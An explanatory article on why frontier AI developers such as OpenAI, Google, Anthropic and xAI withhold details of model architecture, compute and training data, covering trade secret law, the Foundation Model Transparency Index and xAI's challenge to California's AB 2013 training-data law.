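# Competition and safety as reasons for withholding frontier AI model details, and the critics of that secrecy

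## What developers can disclose about a model, and when the law protects a secret

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models available or in development at a given time. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have mostly decided for themselves how much to disclose about how they make them, though lawmakers in the European Union and California have begun to set a minimum. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for leaving out nearly everything about how it built the model, and most of its rivals have since withheld similar information.

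Defenders of withholding model details argue that publishing them would give expensive work to competitors or dangerous knowledge to people who would misuse it. Critics argue that secrecy stops copyright holders, regulators and scientists from checking what the companies have done. Confidentiality may have protected real commercial or safety interests, shielded developers from scrutiny, or both.

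A good deal depends on which fact is at issue, and on whether the developer is merely staying silent or asserting a legal right.

### The facts a developer can publish or keep back

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, drew up a long inventory of these facts. They scored 13 companies on 100 items of disclosure, 34 of which concern the resources that go into building a model: 20 items on data, nine on computing, and a few on methods, cost and organisation. The average score was about 41 out of 100, and training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. (The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the team rewrote many of the items in between, so part of the fall may come from harder questions.)

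A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its architecture specifies what kinds of layers the function has, how many there are, and how information passes between them. Its parameter count is the number of adjustable values in that design. Rivals want both details because they could learn which choices worked at a scale where experiments are very expensive, and could estimate what the model costs to run. Academic researchers want them because it is hard to explain why one model beats another without knowing how either works.

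Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and hardware means the type and number of chips used. A competitor can use the two together to work out roughly how long the training took and what it cost. Regulators want the compute figure because some laws, including the EU's AI Act, use it to identify models that carry extra duties, and people who study AI's energy use want it too. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024, along with an estimate of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, but Wan and colleagues found that it disclosed neither compute nor electricity use in 2025.

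More people have a stake in the training data than in anything else on the list. A developer may crawl websites, download existing public datasets, license archives from publishers, reuse its customers' conversations, pay people to write examples, or generate text with another model. Training-data composition refers to which of these sources a model was trained on and in what proportions. Copyright holders want the sources named so they can find out whether the developer copied their work. Privacy authorities want to know whether the data includes personal information and whether users knew their conversations would be used for training. Rivals want to know about any sources they lack.

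Researchers and safety evaluators have their own reasons for wanting to know where training data comes from, and Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, sets out several. Knowing the sources helps them look for biases and judge the risk of data poisoning, where someone plants material that makes a model behave unsafely in certain circumstances. It also helps them interpret test results, because if the test questions were in the training data, a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, had inadvertently ended up in GPT-4's training data, and it left those results out. An outsider without access to the data would have struggled to establish that. According to Wan and colleagues, none of the 13 companies adequately discloses how far its training data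 overlaps with its tests.

Developers then filter the data they have collected, removing duplicates, broken entries and often whole categories of material they consider useless or harmful. Privacy authorities want to know whether this step removes names and addresses, and safety evaluators want to know whether it removes material such as instructions for making weapons. Rivals want to learn from the developer's judgement. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing against California's training-data law, xAI, which makes the Grok models, argued that disclosing its cleaning methods would show competitors which data it believes improves a model most.

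The training method is the sequence of steps that turns data into a finished model. Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of material. They then fine-tune it with smaller, more carefully chosen datasets and techniques such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for preferred answers. Rivals want to know the method. Safety evaluators also want to know it, because the rewards shape how a model behaves, sometimes in ways nobody intended. The method also includes any distillation, which means training on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. The company that developed the other model would presumably want to know about this.

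A model's weights are the values that its parameters have at the end of training. They amount to the model itself, so anyone who holds the file can run it, alter it or try to strip out its safeguards, which is why competitors and would-be misusers want it. Safety researchers want it so that they can study the model's inner workings directly. Publishing the weights reveals the architecture and the parameter count, since nobody could run the file without them, but the developer can still withhold details of the data and the compute. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of the models that Wan and colleagues assessed, yet the three companies averaged 30 out of 100, well below the mean for all companies.

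### What makes a secret a trade secret

Plenty of confidential information has no special legal standing. To count as a trade secret it must pass a test, and the American and European versions of the test are close to each other. The American one is in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section (2021), which Congress amended through the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The European one is in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016). Both require three things:

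1. The information is in fact secret. People who could profit from it, or who work with that kind of information, do not generally know it and cannot readily get hold of it.
2. It has economic value because it is secret.
3. Its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Whether information counts as secret depends on what people in the trade know, and the general public's ignorance matters little. Until 2016 the American statute also referred to "the public", but Congress replaced that with people who can obtain economic value from the information. A training technique that every large laboratory already uses is therefore not a trade secret, even if most people would not understand it. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also excludes an employee's general skill. That exclusion matters in AI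 because researchers often change employers and take what they have learned with them.

A developer might keep a list of the web domains it has scraped, with the share of the training text that came from each. Would that list be a trade secret?

A developer's list of crawled domains can be a trade secret even though every domain on it is public. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, a compilation of public information can qualify if someone has combined it in a novel way, even if every item is well known. The European Union directive similarly covers information that is secret in the "precise configuration and assembly of its components". The owner of one website may see from its server logs that the developer's crawler visited, but cannot learn from them which other domains are on the list or in what proportions. If the developer downloaded a well-known public crawl and used all of it, competitors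 could quickly reconstruct the list, and the claim would probably fail.

Economic value is harder to show. xAI argues that any developer would think of using court websites, but some may also use less obvious sources, such as the legal site Justia, and gain an advantage that lasts as long as rivals do not know. On that reasoning, the value of a domain list as a secret lies almost entirely in its unusual entries and the weighting. The argument is plausible, but a developer has to prove it for its own list. *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, reports that when xAI asked a federal judge to suspend the California law, the judge accepted in March 2026 that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not shown how its own differed from those of its competitors.

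Taking reasonable steps to protect a secret is the easy requirement for a well-run company to meet. xAI lists confidentiality terms for all employees, secure storage, access only for the staff who need a given dataset, and time limits on that access. A developer that had published its domain list in a research paper two years earlier could no longer claim the list as a secret. Careless disclosure in a lawsuit can also end protection. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a Texas case in which a company called WorldVue may have jeopardized its own trade secret through what was revealed in open court, and stresses that whoever claims a secret is responsible for keeping it.

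The level of detail can decide whether information qualifies as a trade secret. Hattingh points out that something specific, such as a recipe or a set of manufacturing instructions, is easier to claim as a trade secret than a general description, which gives a competitor little to copy. The full domain list with percentages might well qualify, while the statement "we trained on publicly available web pages" almost certainly would not, even though both describe the same data. Much of the argument over disclosure laws is about where a required summary falls between those two.

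Even a valid trade secret gives its owner less protection than a patent. It protects against theft, bribery, breach of confidence and similar misconduct, but a rival may lawfully arrive at the same list independently. The U.S. Code also expressly treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to learn a secret. The European Union directive has mostly the same rules, though it lets a contract forbid reverse engineering. The directive also protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing, if they acted in the public interest. An employee who leaked the domain list because it showed illegal copying might therefore have a defence in Europe.

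The three-part test for a trade secret covers neither the danger of disclosure nor the holder's reason for secrecy. A developer may have an excellent safety reason for withholding a training method, but trade secret law will protect the method only if it is worth money as a secret. A company that hides its data sources mainly to avoid being sued could still hold a valid trade secret in them, provided that rivals would find the list valuable. A court can therefore uphold a claim without deciding why the company wanted secrecy. The European Union directive does mention a "legitimate interest" in confidentiality, but in its preamble, outside the three-part definition.

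### Not publishing, claiming protection, and refusing an authority

Discussions of AI secrecy often run together three acts that have little in common legally.

A developer needs no legal basis for choosing not to publish information about a model, and the information need not be a trade secret or valuable. When a company leaves the parameter count out of a model's documentation and cites "competitive reasons", it is explaining a choice, and nobody has tested that explanation.

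A company that makes a legal claim to a trade secret must show that the information meets the three elements, and the claim can be rejected. Companies can use such claims against competitors or the state. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired away xAI employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit because xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). In its challenge to the California law, xAI argues that its dataset information is property and that forcing it to publish that information without compensation violates the US Constitution.

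That second use arises when a statute requires disclosure, because a developer that withholds the information then needs a ground for refusing, which some statutes provide. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. AB 2013, the state's training-data law, has no such exception.

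Refusing information to a court or a regulator is the hardest of these acts to justify, and protecting a trade secret is usually not a sufficient reason. Under the American rule of procedure quoted in *Biazari v. Capital Safety, Inc. et al*, a judge may forbid a litigant to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business or research information, or may set limits on who sees them and how. The rule covers more information than trade secret law does, but the party that wants protection must show good cause. *The Attorneys’ Eyes Only Designation and Other Disclosure Restrictions*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, quotes a federal court in Michigan that held that a litigant cannot withhold relevant evidence merely because it would expose trade secrets.

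Litigants tend to get controlled access instead. In the copyright suit that the New York Times and other newspapers brought against OpenAI, the two sides agreed on a procedure for inspecting training data that OpenAI had never published, and a magistrate judge approved it in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024). The newspapers' lawyers and experts could search the data on a secured computer in a room at OpenAI's offices or another secure location. They had to leave their phones outside and sign a log, and they could take notes but not copy the data into them. OpenAI could watch from outside the room to check that nobody was recording. The data was labeled "attorneys' eyes only", but the newspapers kept the right to contest that label, so the order left open whether any of the data was a trade secret.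 Authors suing Anthropic got a similar secure room under a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025).

European law takes the same position more explicitly. The trade secrets directive does not affect any rule that requires companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or to the authorities in the public interest. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied similar reasoning to data protection, in a case about a person's right to an explanation of an automated decision. It held that a company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

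## What developers have withheld since 2019, and the reasons they gave

OpenAI first held back a language model in February 2019, when it withheld GPT-2, which could write a page or so of coherent text. It gave safety as its only reason. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam.

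OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It published most of the facts about how it had built the model, including the parameter count (1.5 billion), the size of the dataset (40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages) and the rule for choosing the pages (those that Reddit users had linked to and at least mildly upvoted). It also released a much smaller version for researchers to try. OpenAI admitted that it was not sure the decision was right and that other groups could reproduce the work, so it mainly hoped to allow time for a discussion.

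OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. In May 2019 it published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the larger versions with partners in AI and security. In November it published the full model with its code and weights, hoping this would help people detect the model's output. The original announcement quoted the company charter's prediction that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and did not mention competitors.

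GPT-3 followed in 2020 and is a useful baseline, because OpenAI withheld the weights but still published a great deal. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate for eight sizes of model. It explains how the researchers cleaned and supplemented Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and lists the data sources with each one's share of the training mix. It even reports that a bug in the filter left some test material in the training data, and that training the model again would have cost too much.

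They also charted the training compute, though a reader could have worked it out anyway. A common rule of thumb for this kind of model is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it trains on:

6 × (175 × 10⁹ parameters) × (300 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Anyone who knows two of these quantities can calculate the third, so a developer that wants to keep one secret has to withhold at least two.

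The GPT-3 paper described Books1 and Books2, which together supplied about 16% of the training mix, only as "two internet-based books corpora". An author could not tell from this description whether OpenAI had used a particular book. OpenAI went on to disclose even less before GPT-4. According to a table in *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of security research with language models, OpenAI did not disclose what data it had added for GPT-3.5 in 2022.

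### GPT-4 and the "competitive landscape"

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that explains its omissions in a single sentence. OpenAI declined to give further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method "or similar", citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models like GPT-4.

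| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Layers | 96 | Withheld |
| Training data | Filtered Common Crawl 60%, WebText2 22%, Books1 8%, Books2 8%, Wikipedia 3% | "Publicly available data" and licensed data |
| Length of training | 300 billion tokens | Withheld |
| Training compute | Charted for each model | Withheld |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Chips withheld; Microsoft Azure named as the host |

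*OpenAI* (2024), an item-by-item assessment of GPT-4 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), quotes OpenAI's sentence to explain a score of zero on at least 11 items. These include energy use and carbon emissions, which the sentence does not mention.

Most of what OpenAI published about GPT-4 concerned the finished model: exam results, benchmark scores, and a system card describing the risks it foresaw and the tests it had run. OpenAI also disclosed a few facts about how it built the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI fine-tuned it on human feedback and filtered some sexual content out of the training data.

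The report's charts of performance against compute show how much a developer can publish without giving a number away. OpenAI's researchers trained small models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to the results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the compute, L is the model's prediction error, and c is the error that no amount of compute would remove. The curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. But OpenAI left out the values of a, b and c, and it scaled the chart so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. As a result, readers can see that the method works but can't tell how large the training run was.

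OpenAI also promised to give further technical details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

The report does not rank the two reasons or match them to particular details, but Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, ranked them in interviews that week. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, Kahn (2023) reported for Fortune that Sutskever attributed the secrecy mainly to "a competitive environment" and said OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He said safety would matter more in future, when models' abilities "could be easily very harmful".

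Sutskever told The Verge that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding details about GPT-4, according to Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to build the same thing. He expected the safety reason to catch up as models became more powerful.

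In March 2023 OpenAI's chief scientist described safety largely as a future reason for withholding details of GPT-4. In 2019 the company had given safety as its only reason for withholding parts of GPT-2, a far weaker model. OpenAI temporarily held back things people could use, such as GPT-2's weights, but described how it had made them, which it did not do for GPT-4.

Sutskever's best-known remark in the interview came when Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong," he replied. "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it makes no sense to open-source AI if it is eventually going to be extraordinarily powerful. Fortune (2023) and Silicon Republic (2023) both included his comments in their coverage of the backlash. But open-sourcing a model means releasing the model itself, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-3 either. Sutskever did not show in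 the interview that disclosing a parameter count or a list of data sources would also be dangerous.

Vincent also asked whether legal liability was one reason for withholding the training data. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and said OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

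### What other developers did after GPT-4

Google released PaLM 2 two months after GPT-4 came out. It withheld the model's size and the details of its architecture, and its report gave no reason. Google did name broad kinds of training data, which *Chasing Shadows* lists as multilingual web pages, books, Wikipedia, news and dialogue, and collections of code and mathematics. It did not disclose how much data it had used for fine-tuning.

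Google was similarly vague about proportions in later models. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how models combine pieces of words, describes what developers had published about their training mixtures. For Gemma 2, a family of smaller models with public weights, Google named types of data but not their shares. It said only that it had chosen the mixture through ablations (varying the data and comparing the results), much as it had for the first Gemini models. Alibaba gave a total of 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 but no breakdown. Falcon's developers published a table of their sources and the share each contributed.

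Meta stopped listing its training data sources in 2023. *LLaMA* (2023), published that February, listed them with percentages and named Books3, a collection of books that later featured in copyright suits. *Llama 2* (2023), published in July, described the data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". It said Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens, used no data from its own products, and tried to remove data from sites known to hold a lot of personal information. Meta also released the weights. Its description of the data gave no reason for dropping the list of sources. Copyright is an obvious possible reason, given Books3, but the timing alone does not prove it.

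Meta resumed partial disclosure in 2024, when it reported that the training mixture for Llama 3 was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. It still named no sources. Disclosing proportions but not sources is slightly odd if competition was the main worry, because rivals care about proportions at least as much as copyright holders do, and copyright holders mostly want the names. However, the categories are too broad to have been much use to a rival.

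OpenAI continued to disclose little about its training data. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge in language models, could report only that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a cut-off date of October 2023 and was trained on a "wide variety of materials", including publicly available data.

In September 2024 OpenAI began hiding the raw chain of thought of its o1 model, the long intermediate text in which the model worked through a problem before answering. Users saw a summary instead. This was a new kind of withholding because the chain of thought, unlike a parameter count, is part of what the model produces for a paying customer. OpenAI's stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to be able to monitor the model's reasoning. A rival could use the full text for distillation, which helps explain the competitive concern.

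In an online question-and-answer session in early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was "on the wrong side of history" about openness and that he favoured publishing more research, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had just shaken the industry with a strong model whose weights anyone could download. But Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI met none of their criteria on compute, the properties of the training data, or basic model information for o3, its flagship model that spring.

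In 2025, Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, though it did publish a model card giving the training time (7.38 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips) and estimated emissions of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. The same year, Google was very late in releasing both the model card and the technical report for Gemini 2.5. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that British lawmakers took up the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. The article gives no reason from either company. A late model card is arguably worse than a missing parameter count, because people start using the model before they can read about its tests and known risks.

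### The reasons companies gave item by item

The most detailed reasons since GPT-4 come from the reports used for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which cover 100 possible disclosures one at a time. Wan and colleagues found that companies had become more willing to explain why they withheld information, where previously they had often written nothing.

Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 items, saying the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". This reason is purely commercial, which is slightly surprising from a company that emphasizes safety so heavily, although Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic has also cited security as a reason for withholding some information. Amazon acknowledged not publishing information on 33 items, but Wan and colleagues don't quote a reason from the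 company.

Google acknowledged the same on 30 items and in some cases gave a reason specific to the topic:

- For training data and how it acquired the data, the risk of data poisoning.
- For compute and architecture, the risk of revealing trade secrets and helping people to reverse-engineer the model.
- For environmental impact, the lack of a standard way to report it.
- For the total cost of the model, the confidentiality of business information.
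- For some questions about distribution and effects on society, the difficulty of measuring them.

Google went further on compute. It argued that a FLOP figure, together with the number of parameters, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", and that "bad actors" could combine such numbers to work out still more. Google is right that the numbers can be combined, since dividing the training compute by six times the parameter count gives a fair estimate of how much text the developer used. Like OpenAI in 2023, Google gave commercial and safety reasons together for the same refusal.

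Google and Anthropic both described how they protect their model weights against theft, despite any security concerns about doing so. They and six other companies got the point for that item.

Anthropic and OpenAI now disclose and withhold very similar information. Claude 4 and o3 each met 60% of the criteria on risks and 80% of those on safety measures built into the model, but none on compute or the properties of the training data. The companies' system cards can be very long yet contain almost no information about what went into the models.

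### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measured

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The first, released in October 2023, rated ten companies (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023). The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

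For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to prepare a report on their flagship model, and seven did. The team wrote reports for six more companies from public documents, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two researchers then independently marked each item yes or no. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the remaining cases by discussion. The companies could contest the results, and that stage raised scores by almost ten points on average.

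The score measures what a company tells the public, so it is weak evidence of how well the company behaves. It also depends on how much effort the company puts into reporting. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the team had to write, partly because they could disclose information that outsiders could not have found. A company can sometimes earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming who has it.

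Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. One company said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third company objected that this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, though the three top scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses.

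Those three are IBM (95 points), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba form a middle group that averages 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI average 15. Scores vary most on the 34 items about how a company builds its model, where IBM got every point and Midjourney and Mistral got none.

Wan and colleagues conclude from this spread that transparency depends mostly on how much a company values it, since nothing in the industry prevented IBM from scoring 95. That seems right for IBM, but IBM's score is weak evidence about frontier developers. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and Writer spent $7 million to $8 million on its own model. These are small sums for the leading laboratories, and a company with a modest model has less to lose by describing it. IBM also advertises trustworthiness to its business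 customers, so disclosure helps it sell. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most opaque about the models that probably used the most compute. A real competitive interest would produce that pattern, but so would a wish to avoid scrutiny, since the largest developers also face the most lawsuits and regulatory attention.

### How much of the 2025 drop is real

The average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the team scored different companies rather than because companies became more secretive. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all new to the index, averaged about 22. Several companies from 2024 were no longer in it, including the one with the top score of 85. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 49 in 2025, only five or six points lower than the year before.

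Harder questions account for some of those remaining points, but nobody can say how many. The team wrote 55 new items, reworked 36 and kept nine unchanged. A company could previously get credit for describing a language model's capabilities as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Some items became easier. For example, the team now asks for the five largest data sources of each kind instead of all of them. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16 despite the harder questions.

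The average change was small, but Mistral dropped from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31, and OpenAI from 49 to 35. The other four companies that lost ground each fell by fewer than ten points. Mistral's fall is the hardest to interpret. It prepared its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship changed from Mistral 7B, whose weights were public, to Medium 3, whose weights were not. Switching to a closed model did make Mistral less open, but part of the 37-point fall probably reflects the missing report. Meta prepared its own report in both years, so a missing report can't explain its fall.

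The clearest evidence of a decline is specific information that companies once disclosed and then stopped disclosing, since this does not depend on how anyone words or weighs the questions. AI21 Labs reported training data of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider for GPT-4 but named no provider for o3. It also described in some detail how it detected and punished misuse of GPT-4, and the o3 system card has much less on this. Meta published the categories of harmful behaviour it considered for Llama 2 but nothing similar for Llama 4.

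One of the listed regressions is less convincing. In 2024, Meta reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total chip-hours but not the number of chips, so it lost the point. Yet chip-hours are more useful for estimating training compute, because an estimate based on the number of chips also requires knowing how long they ran.

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate annual survey of the whole field, repeats the finding that transparency fell in 2025 after rising the year before. Wan and colleagues expected the next scores to improve, particularly on training data, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of that data, and they had aligned their questions with the official template.

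## The case for secrecy on competitive grounds

Most companies have explained their competitive reason for secrecy in a sentence or less. xAI has argued it at length, because it is suing to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, the state's training-data law. Lawyers who advise AI developers have made similar points. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Finding a good way to train a model is expensive, largely because a developer has to pay for many attempts that fail.
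2. A rival who can read the successful recipe does not have to pay for the failures.
3. Patents and copyright do little to stop the rival from using it.
4. A developer who expects rivals to copy it will spend less on looking for better recipes, so AI will improve more slowly.

### Who pays for the failed experiments

In its motion for an injunction, xAI describes pre-training as weeks of work for thousands of graphics chips, at a cost of millions of dollars. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, a news report on the complaint, xAI said that an advanced model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in total and that it had invested billions in its intellectual property. Some of that money paid for trial and error, in which xAI's engineers altered parts of the basic model's code and tested the variations on specially built datasets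 to see which worked best. xAI doesn't state in the motion how much it spent on the variations it discarded, which is the most important figure for the competitive case for secrecy.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose a developer tests 20 data mixtures at $5 million each, then spends $100 million training a full-size model on the best one. It has spent $200 million. A rival who reads the winning mixture spends only the last $100 million. If the two models are equally good, the rival can make money at prices that leave the first developer $100 million short. The experiments are therefore worth running only if the developer stays ahead for long enough:

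E ≤ π × T

Here E is the cost of the experiments, π is the extra profit per month from having the better model, and T is the number of months before rivals catch up. If π is $10 million, the developer needs a lead of ten months to recover E. If it has to publish the recipe on the day of release, T shrinks to the time a rival needs to gather the data and train a copy.

A rival that learns how a model was built still has to buy chips, hire engineers and get the data. The argument for secrecy therefore requires that this knowledge save the rival a large part of the cost. That is an empirical claim, and xAI asserts it in its motion more than it proves it.

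Secrecy also leads companies to duplicate research, a cost that the formula leaves out. If five developers each test the same 20 mixtures in private, they spend $500 million in total to find what one of them could have found for $100 million. The economic case for secrecy holds only if the incentive it gives each company to search outweighs the cost of these repeated searches, and it isn't obvious that it does.

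### Why patents and copyright don't solve the problem

Training recipes are harder to protect with patents than drugs are. A drug company with a patent can publish a new drug's formula and still stop others from selling it. An AI developer would also have to publish how its training method works to patent it, but American courts reject patents on abstract ideas and mathematical formulas, so patents on many training methods could be rejected. Even with a valid patent, the developer would struggle to prove that a rival had infringed it, because the rival trains its models inside its own data centres.

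Copyright covers the text of the training code but not the method the code carries out, so a rival can write its own version. Neither copyright nor patent law covers the fact that a certain source of data makes a model better at law or medicine. Trade secrecy protects that fact as long as nobody else knows it. xAI points out that companies have long relied on trade secrets to develop fertilizers, airplane parts and drinks, and argues that AI should be no different.

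### Data selection as a discovery

xAI's lawsuit concerns data, so its version of the argument treats the choice of data as the discovery worth protecting. It calls training datasets and their uses "valuable precisely because they are not public", in a line that Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes from the complaint. A model that learns from a source its rivals lack can answer in ways theirs can't. For example, a developer might assemble legal briefs on common questions, and its model would then handle those questions better than a model trained only on court websites.

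On this view, the name of a source can be valuable even when the source itself is easy to obtain. There are far more possible datasets than any company can license, clean and test, and the developer has paid to learn which ones are worth the trouble. According to the complaint, if OpenAI found out that xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, and xAI would do the same in reverse.

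The example is a good one, but if every developer had to disclose, xAI would gain everyone else's finds as well as losing exclusive use of its own. A company that searches less than its rivals might gain more than it loses. The harm would fall on whoever searches most, and the investment argument is meant to encourage that searching.

xAI claims much more than the names of unusual sources, and some of its claims are stronger than others. Its claim about the mixture is probably the strongest. A developer can find the right balance of public and private sources, or of text, images and audio, only by testing many combinations, and a rival could copy the answer from a single line of percentages. The claim about quantity is weaker. xAI argues that a competitor who knows the size of its datasets can work out what it is missing and fill the gaps. But a total number of tokens says nothing about which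 sources went into it, and AB 2013 lets developers give the size as a general range.

xAI takes a very broad position on sources. Goodwin's *xAI Challenges California's Training Data* (2026), a law firm alert, reports that xAI regards disclosing any source "beyond the Internet writ large" as losing a trade secret. But a rival would probably learn nothing from reading that a language model had trained on Wikipedia. xAI defended its position on appeal in September 2026. In *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the newsletter Popular AI (2026) reports xAI's argument that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. That is true if the account includes even one unusual source, but not if it lists only the obvious ones.

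Lawyers outside the case have given similar warnings. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) calls the selection and cleaning of data the "secret recipe" of many companies' models, and reports that industry groups fear rivals could use detailed disclosures to reverse-engineer a training strategy. *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013* (McConihe and Cohen, 2026) warns that disclosure may reduce the value of trade secrets, and that a company that admits to using copyrighted material may alert the owners and weaken its position if they sue. The copyright risk is real for the company, but it isn't part of the competitive case for secrecy because it doesn't involve rivals copying the company's work. Law firms advising a client have no reason to separate the two risks.

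xAI also argues that the public would gain very little from disclosure, because people choose a model by how well it works and few could do anything with a list of datasets. In its complaint, it asks how a consumer could know whether a model that gives driving directions is better for having trained on ten thousand road maps instead of one thousand. Competitors have the expertise to use such facts, so in xAI's view the law mostly gives them "a roadmap", as quoted in National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026). This may well be right about ordinary users, but it leaves out copyright holders and researchers, who have asked for the information most persistently.

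xAI also objects to the timing. It began collecting data in the spring of 2023, legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and the law reaches back to models released since January 2022. A retroactive rule cannot discourage spending that has already happened. It can, however, teach developers that a state may later publish whatever they discover now, and this could make them more cautious. Sokhansanj thinks the retroactivity could strengthen xAI's constitutional claim, since a company's reasonable expectations at the time it invested are part of the legal test.

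### Rivals that a disclosure law does not reach

Some competitors can read the summaries that developers post publicly under AB 2013 without having to publish their own. The law applies to developers that offer generative AI to Californians, whether the system is free or paid, and regardless of the developer's size or where it has its headquarters. It does not apply to a company that sells only in other countries. A newcomer still training its first model does not have to publish either, because the duty starts when a developer releases a system to the public. Systems built for national security and supplied only to the federal government are also exempt.

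This matters for the investment argument because a developer inside the law gives up its discoveries and gets nothing in return from a competitor outside it. McConihe and Cohen report a related complaint from industry critics that the law imposes heavier burdens than other jurisdictions do and could hold back innovation.

The argument is strongest when one state acts alone, and weakens as more governments adopt similar rules. It also depends on how much detail the law requires, since a vague summary gives a foreign rival hardly any advantage.

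xAI reads the exemptions as an admission by California that the information is valuable. That seems a stretch. A state might want to hide the training data of a military system from an enemy without thinking that the same kind of data has much commercial value in a chatbot.

### Why companies sue rivals and departing staff

Engineers can also take a recipe with them when they leave. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that attorneys see two reasons for the growing number of trade secret lawsuits: fierce competition for AI engineers, and the "relative paucity" of other legal protection for AI technology. California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop an employee from joining a competitor, which gives companies there another reason to sue when departing researchers take secrets with them.

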